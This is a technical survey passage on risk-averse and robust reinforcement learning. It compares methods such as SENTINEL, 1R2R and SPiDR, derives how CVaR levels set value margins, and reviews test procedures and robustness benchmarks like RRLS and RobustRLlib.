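Raising model uncertainty from 0 to 1 increases the joint margin by only 5%, so an agent using the joint measure in a noisy environment would barely avoid places where its model is poor. It would avoid them even less if it used a learned ensemble whose spread is too small. With separate measures, the designer can compensate by making $\rho_E$ more cautious. Making a joint measure more cautious would also make the agent more averse to the environment's randomness.

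Applying the joint approach at every step can also understate the importance of model error. Suppose each step has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 3 and the same fixed model error with a standard deviation of 1. At any single step, the standard deviation from chance is three times as large. Over 100 steps, the chance errors partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of 30, while that of the model error grows to 100. SENTINEL avoids this problem by applying its measures to predictions of the total return.

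SENTINEL trains several networks, each on a different random part of the data, to predict the full distribution of returns. The differences between the networks represent model uncertainty. Eriksson and colleagues tested four networks in a highway simulator with ten other cars and counted crashes over 20 training runs.

| Training method | Average return | Crashes per run |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no risk aversion | 26.0 | 840 |
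| Four networks, no risk aversion | 26.6 | 617 |
| Four networks, additive rule | 26.8 | 646 |
| Four networks, CVaR for each kind of uncertainty | 27.4 | 341 |

Eriksson and colleagues prove that the additive rule is equivalent to using the mean for $\rho_E$, so it is cautious only about chance. Caution about chance alone led to no fewer crashes than there were with the risk-neutral ensemble, while adding caution about the models cut crashes by almost half. This supports using a separate risk measure for model uncertainty.

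However, the experiment doesn't include an agent with one joint measure, and 1R2R's experiments don't include an agent with separate measures. Using CVaR twice can also be much more cautious than using it once at the same level. At $q=0.25$, one CVaR can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 4, and two can multiply it by up to 16. A fair test would adjust the levels until both agents were equally cautious overall.

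Even so, separate measures look like the better default. Rigter and colleagues themselves suggest them as future work, especially when the estimates of chance variation or model uncertainty are poorly calibrated. A joint measure makes sense when chance variation is small, as in the standard robot benchmarks, or when the program can't tell it apart from model uncertainty. It also suits an owner who has good estimates of both and cares only about how bad a single run can be.

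### Matching the method to the problem

The choice of method depends on the available data and on whether there is a strict safety budget. SPiDR is the only method in this group designed to keep a separate cost within a limit. The others optimize a single score, so their designers would have to build safety into the reward.

| Situation | Method | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MDP with a posterior | Mixed-integer program | Grows quickly with states and samples | Wrong prior or model family |
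| Posterior, too many states for the program | Soft-robust value iteration | One small linear program or sort per state and update | Every-step objective can be too cautious |
| Few unknown parameters, visible chance events | Bayesian risk MDP | 4 to 49 minutes for six-step inventory | No learning about actions not tried |
| Varied recorded data, no simulator | 1R2R | 16–24 hours on one older graphics card | Settings need real trials |
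| Recorded data from good policies | CQL or TD3+BC | No transition model to train | No control over the risk level |
| Adjustable simulator, no separate safety limit | EPOpt | About $1/q$ episodes for each one used | Missing faults |
| Adjustable simulator and a safety budget | SPiDR | Slightly more than domain randomization | $\lambda$ too small, or simulators that agree and are wrong |
| Learning during operation, with crashes tolerable | SENTINEL | Several value networks | Crashes while learning |

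## Setting the risk level and testing the policy

All of these methods have a setting for caution, such as a tail fraction $q$, a Wang parameter $\eta$ or the size of SPiDR's penalty. The same setting can barely reduce the return or eliminate most of it, depending on how much the models differ and how far ahead the agent looks.

### What a risk level costs

Wang and Zhou calculate this cost for CVaR over a Dirichlet posterior, applied at every step. Let $V$ be a policy's true value, $\hat V$ its value under the risk-averse Bellman equation, $P$ the matrix of true transition probabilities under the policy, $I$ the identity matrix and $N$ the total number of observed transitions. As $N$ grows, $\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P)(\hat V - V)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean $\gamma\lambda$ and standard deviation $\gamma\sigma$, where

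$$\lambda(s) = -\kappa(q)\,\sigma(s), \qquad \kappa(q)=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(q))}{q}.$$

Here $\sigma(s)^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, divided by the share of the observations that come from state $s$ and the policy's action there. Because $\lambda$ is negative, the risk-averse value falls below the true one on average, by a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. (The rearranged formula after the theorem in their paper has the wrong sign.)

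Suppose the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its value has a standard deviation of 40. After 100 observations of this state and action, the estimated average has a standard error of $40/\sqrt{100}=4$. Since $\kappa(0.1)$ is 1.755, CVaR at $q=0.1$ subtracts about 7 from that average. After 400 observations, it subtracts about 3.5.

With $\gamma=0.9$, the margin of 7 becomes 6.3 after discounting. If every state the agent visits has the same margin, the total is $6.3/(1-0.9)$, or about 63.

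The theorem also suggests a way to choose $q$. In the one-state case, sampling noise shifts the estimate by about 4 in either direction, while the margin is 7, so the risk-averse value exceeds the true value in only about 4% of data sets. At $q=1/8$ it does so in 5%, so it works like a 95% lower confidence bound.

Independent errors partly cancel over a run while the margins add up, so a policy that passes through many uncertain states needs much less caution at each one. Over 25 equally uncertain states, ignoring discounting, $q\approx 0.81$ at each state is enough for a 95% bound on the total. This may partly explain why 1R2R worked best at $q=0.9$ on most of its data sets.

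Wang and Zhou tested the theorem on Frozen Lake, a game on a 16-square grid. The errors approached the predicted distribution as the data grew from 10,000 to 1,000,000 transitions. Even 10,000 transitions is a lot for 16 squares, and the formula is only a rough guide when data is scarce, which is when caution matters most.

### Three settings, one margin

If the next-state value has a standard deviation of $\sigma_\mu$ across models at every state, the total margin is approximately

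$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa(q)\,\sigma_\mu.$$

Very different settings can therefore produce the same margin. Each row below gives a total of about 63:

| Spread across models, $\sigma_\mu$ | Discount factor | Tail fraction $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The spread matters far more than $q$. If a learned ensemble has only half the true spread, the designer would have to lower $q$ from 0.1 to 0.0006 to compensate, and that tail is too small to estimate with any practical number of sampled models. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total margin by 11 if the spread and $q$ stay the same. The values usually grow too, so the designer should look at the margin as a share of the value.

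It makes sense to choose $q$ last, after the planning horizon and the spread of $\mu$. The task determines the horizon, and the designer can check the spread against prediction errors on held-out data. A $q$ tuned to compensate for a badly calibrated $\mu$ will be wrong as soon as the ensemble changes.

### Risk levels during learning

Wang and Zhou also tested how the risk level affects an agent that keeps learning. Their agent draws $1/q$ (rounded up) models from the posterior and finds the policy with the best every-step CVaR over them. It follows that policy for a while, then updates the posterior. With $q=1$ this is Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one model and acts as if it were true. They measured regret, the total value lost compared with following the best policy from the start.

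In the first experiment, the agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose average rewards depended on three observed numbers. Agents with $q=0.5$ and $q=0.2$ had less regret than Thompson sampling. The agent with $q=0.1$ had the least regret up to about 50,000 rounds but the most by 200,000. It avoided poor options early but seems to have explored too little to find the best ones.

The second experiment used Frozen Lake. The player has to reach a corner of the grid without falling into any of four holes, and each move goes sideways half of the time. A player who falls into a hole escapes on each try with an unknown probability. The best of the four risk levels depended on this probability:

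| Chance of escape per try | Best $q$ among 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |

A hole that traps the player for a long time is worth avoiding even if the route is longer. If escape is easy, falling in causes little delay, and the player learns that holes are harmless. But a designer who already knew the escape probability would have less need for a risk measure.

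More caution also took more computation, because the number of models grows with $1/q$. Runs took 10 seconds with Thompson sampling, 34 at $q=0.1$ and 253 at $q=0.01$. Even where $q=0.01$ did best, it was only slightly better than $q=0.1$.

These experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from risk aversion. Drawing more models also makes an agent act less randomly, even if it simply averages them. Wang and Zhou credit both risk aversion and reduced exploration for the improvement, but they didn't test a risk-neutral agent that draws several models.

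Their regret bounds don't help much in choosing a level either. For the ten-option problem, the bound on ordinary regret contains the factor $(4\sqrt\pi e)^{(1+q)/q}$, which is about 7,000 at $q=0.5$ and more than $10^{14}$ at $q=0.1$. The proof also requires a much wider sampling distribution, which made the agent perform far worse in the experiment.

### A test procedure

Testing has to separate the effect of the risk measure from the effect of $\mu$, and both from luck. A reasonable procedure is:

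1. Set some models aside before training. With a posterior, these can be extra draws. With recorded data, set aside whole episodes and fit separate models to them.
2. Train policies at several risk levels, each with several random seeds. Include a risk-neutral version that uses the same $\mu$ and the same number of models per target.
3. Run all the policies on the same held-out models, with enough episodes per model to average out chance.
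4. Report the mean return, the average over a fixed worst fraction of the models and the share of models under which the policy breaks its safety budget, each with an error estimate.
5. Repeat the test with disturbances that $\mu$ leaves out.

Testing a policy on new models drawn from $\mu$ shows whether it has overfit to its training sample. Because both sets of models come from the same distribution, this test can't show whether $\mu$ itself is wrong. The fifth step therefore matters most for a robot that will work somewhere new.

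The risk-neutral version is the most important control. Without it, readers of the original RAMU experiment would have credited the risk measure with all of the improvement in safety.

Comparing methods over a range of settings is also fairer, since a designer can make almost any method look safer by increasing its caution. Lobo and colleagues plotted the mean return against the tail average for several values of $\lambda$, their weight on CVaR. The older robust methods in the comparison had no such setting, so the researchers shrank those methods' ambiguity sets by the same factor. At a given mean return, the method with the higher tail average is better.

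If a policy stays within its budget under all of 50 independently drawn models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is still 5.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 models with no violations.

The number of training seeds matters when judging a method rather than one policy. Even if five seeds all produce safe policies, the next training run could still have a 45% chance of producing an unsafe one. For RobustRLlib, their library of robust algorithms, Chen and colleagues sensibly calculate intervals by resampling the training seeds, after averaging the 20 test episodes for each seed. A team that will use only one policy can put more of its effort into testing that policy under many models.

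Choosing the risk level that scores best on the held-out models makes that level's score on them too optimistic, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. The final score should come from a third set of models not used for training or for choosing the risk level.

### What the benchmarks measure

Several public benchmarks test policies in changed environments. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varies up to three physical parameters of simulated robots over an evenly spaced grid and reports the average and worst scores. The table rescales these scores so that 0 matches TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, and 1 matches M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameters it can find. Each value is an average over five tasks and ten seeds.

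| Method | Average over the grid | Worst point on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL, an adversary that pushes the robot | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP, an adversary that alters its actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

RARL is a clear example of too much caution. It improved worst-case performance in every task, but its average performance was lower than ordinary training's in three of the five. NR-MDP did worse than ordinary training in both the average and the worst case. It closely resembles the adversarial method that rivalled RAMU for safety, but its adversary alters every action instead of sometimes taking over, so the result may not apply to that method.

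The benchmark scores are noisy. On the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of 3.3, and Zouitine and colleagues say that such variation often prevents statistical conclusions. Reporting the worst grid point also biases the score downward. If 100 points had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest would appear about 2.5 below the true score. The tail average over the grid would be less sensitive to this bias, but the benchmark doesn't report it.

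An even grid also gives extreme environments as much weight as ordinary ones. For instance, the four-legged robot's torso mass runs from 0.1 to 3.0, although its normal value is 0.33. Averaging over the grid therefore implies a $\mu$ that an engineer would be unlikely to believe.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and also disturbs the agent's observations and actions. Existing algorithms often fell short on the harder tasks, even with only one kind of disturbance at a time. The theory of uncertain transition models does not cover observation errors, because it assumes that the agent sees the true state.

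RobustRLlib is the most recent and broadest of the three. Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms under 220 disturbances at four levels of severity. For walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity by 10% and the most severe by 40%. The robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. The scale usually runs from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert or another strong reference policy.

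Part of that lead came from better underlying algorithms. The two families of online robust methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points over the ordinary algorithms they were built on. The three offline families gained 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1 points, and the intervals for the last two include zero. Methods also didn't reliably do best against the disturbance they were designed for. For example, the best online method when the disturbance affected actions was one trained against false observations.

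RAMU, the library's only method based on a distortion risk measure, was not part of this comparison. It appears only in the humanoid and drawer tests, which are not fully held out from training. For example, the methods that trained with randomized conditions have a listed command delay range of 20 to 60 milliseconds, and the humanoid's safety test used delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. No large benchmark yet tests coherent distortion measures under graded disturbances.

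Chen and colleagues tested a policy in simulation for a two-armed robot that works from camera images. They also measured delays and command errors on the real robot and marked them on the test's severity scale, where the real delay of 83 milliseconds fell at the second of four levels. A designer can use such measurements to tell which test results matter for the actual robot. In simulation, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur, which no distribution over transition models would cover.

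Some studies measure robustness by how much performance drops. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that its method's score fell by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, under mild changes to a robot's movement, while the scores of two competing methods fell by more than half. The percentage should always appear with the score, because a policy that does badly everywhere can also show a small drop.

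### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy stops acting, or keeps every limit but earns almost nothing | Total margin too large | Compare its return with that of doing nothing |
| Good scores on training models, poor ones on held-out models | Too few models, or a policy that exploits their errors | Train on more models and test on ones fitted to other data |
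| The policy changes when $n$ doubles | Small-sample bias, or chance variation in the targets | Increase $n$, and share random numbers between models |
| Changing $q$ has no effect | $n$ below $1/q$, or models that barely differ | Print the spread of the targets |
| The risk-neutral version does just as well | The benefit comes from $\mu$ | Drop the risk measure |
| More caution worsens the held-out tail | Unstable training, or a $\mu$ with the wrong bad cases | Compare seeds, then revise $\mu$ |

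The first of these can become permanent. In the earlier example, the uncertain action leads to a next state worth 80 on average, or 73 after CVaR at $q=0.1$ with 100 observations. Suppose another action leads to a state that is certainly worth 75. The agent takes the safe action, even though the other is better on average. It would switch after about 200 observations of the uncertain action, but it doesn't collect them because it no longer takes that action. A violation rate of zero would look excellent here despite the lost return, so the return has to appear beside it.

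### Choosing the level without real trials

Rigter and colleagues tuned the risk level for 1R2R with trials in the real task, which a hospital with only past records can't do. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who showed how each algorithm's performance changes with the number of real trials used for tuning. They concluded that copying the recorded behaviour outperformed all the baselines. A reported score means little without the number of real trials used for tuning.

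Critics' estimates can be compared from records alone, but they can't be used to choose a risk level, because a more cautious critic gives lower values by design. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, ranks policies by their average critic value at the end of training. If this ranking were used to choose a risk level, it would favour the least cautious setting. With a total margin of 63, the same policy would score 63 points lower at $q=0.1$ than at $q=1$.

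The candidates therefore need a common evaluation, which is hard to get from records. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that existing methods either have variance that grows exponentially with the number of steps or need tuning themselves. Importance sampling has the first problem. It gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble the new policy's behavior, but such runs can be rare. If the old policy chose between two actions at random, only about one run in a million matches a deterministic new policy for 20 steps. The alternatives fit a value function or a transition model, and someone then has to choose among the fits. Liu and colleagues propose ways to make that choice, and one did well in their tests on a standard control task.

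Records are also least informative about the decisions that change with the risk level. Cautious and bold policies tend to choose the same actions where data are plentiful, because the margin is small there. They tend to differ over actions that the old policy rarely took, and a better evaluation method can't supply the missing observations.

If a few real trials are possible, it is safest to start with the most cautious policy that still does something useful. Its data will narrow $\mu$ in the states it visits, so the margin there will shrink without any change to $q$. Without real trials, a designer can still compare risk levels on models fitted to held-out records and discard any level whose policy does worse than another level's policy on both the mean and the tail.

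The choice among the remaining risk levels depends partly on preference. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few, and suggests letting each patient decide. A hospital could compute policies at three or four levels and show patients the average and bad outcomes under each.
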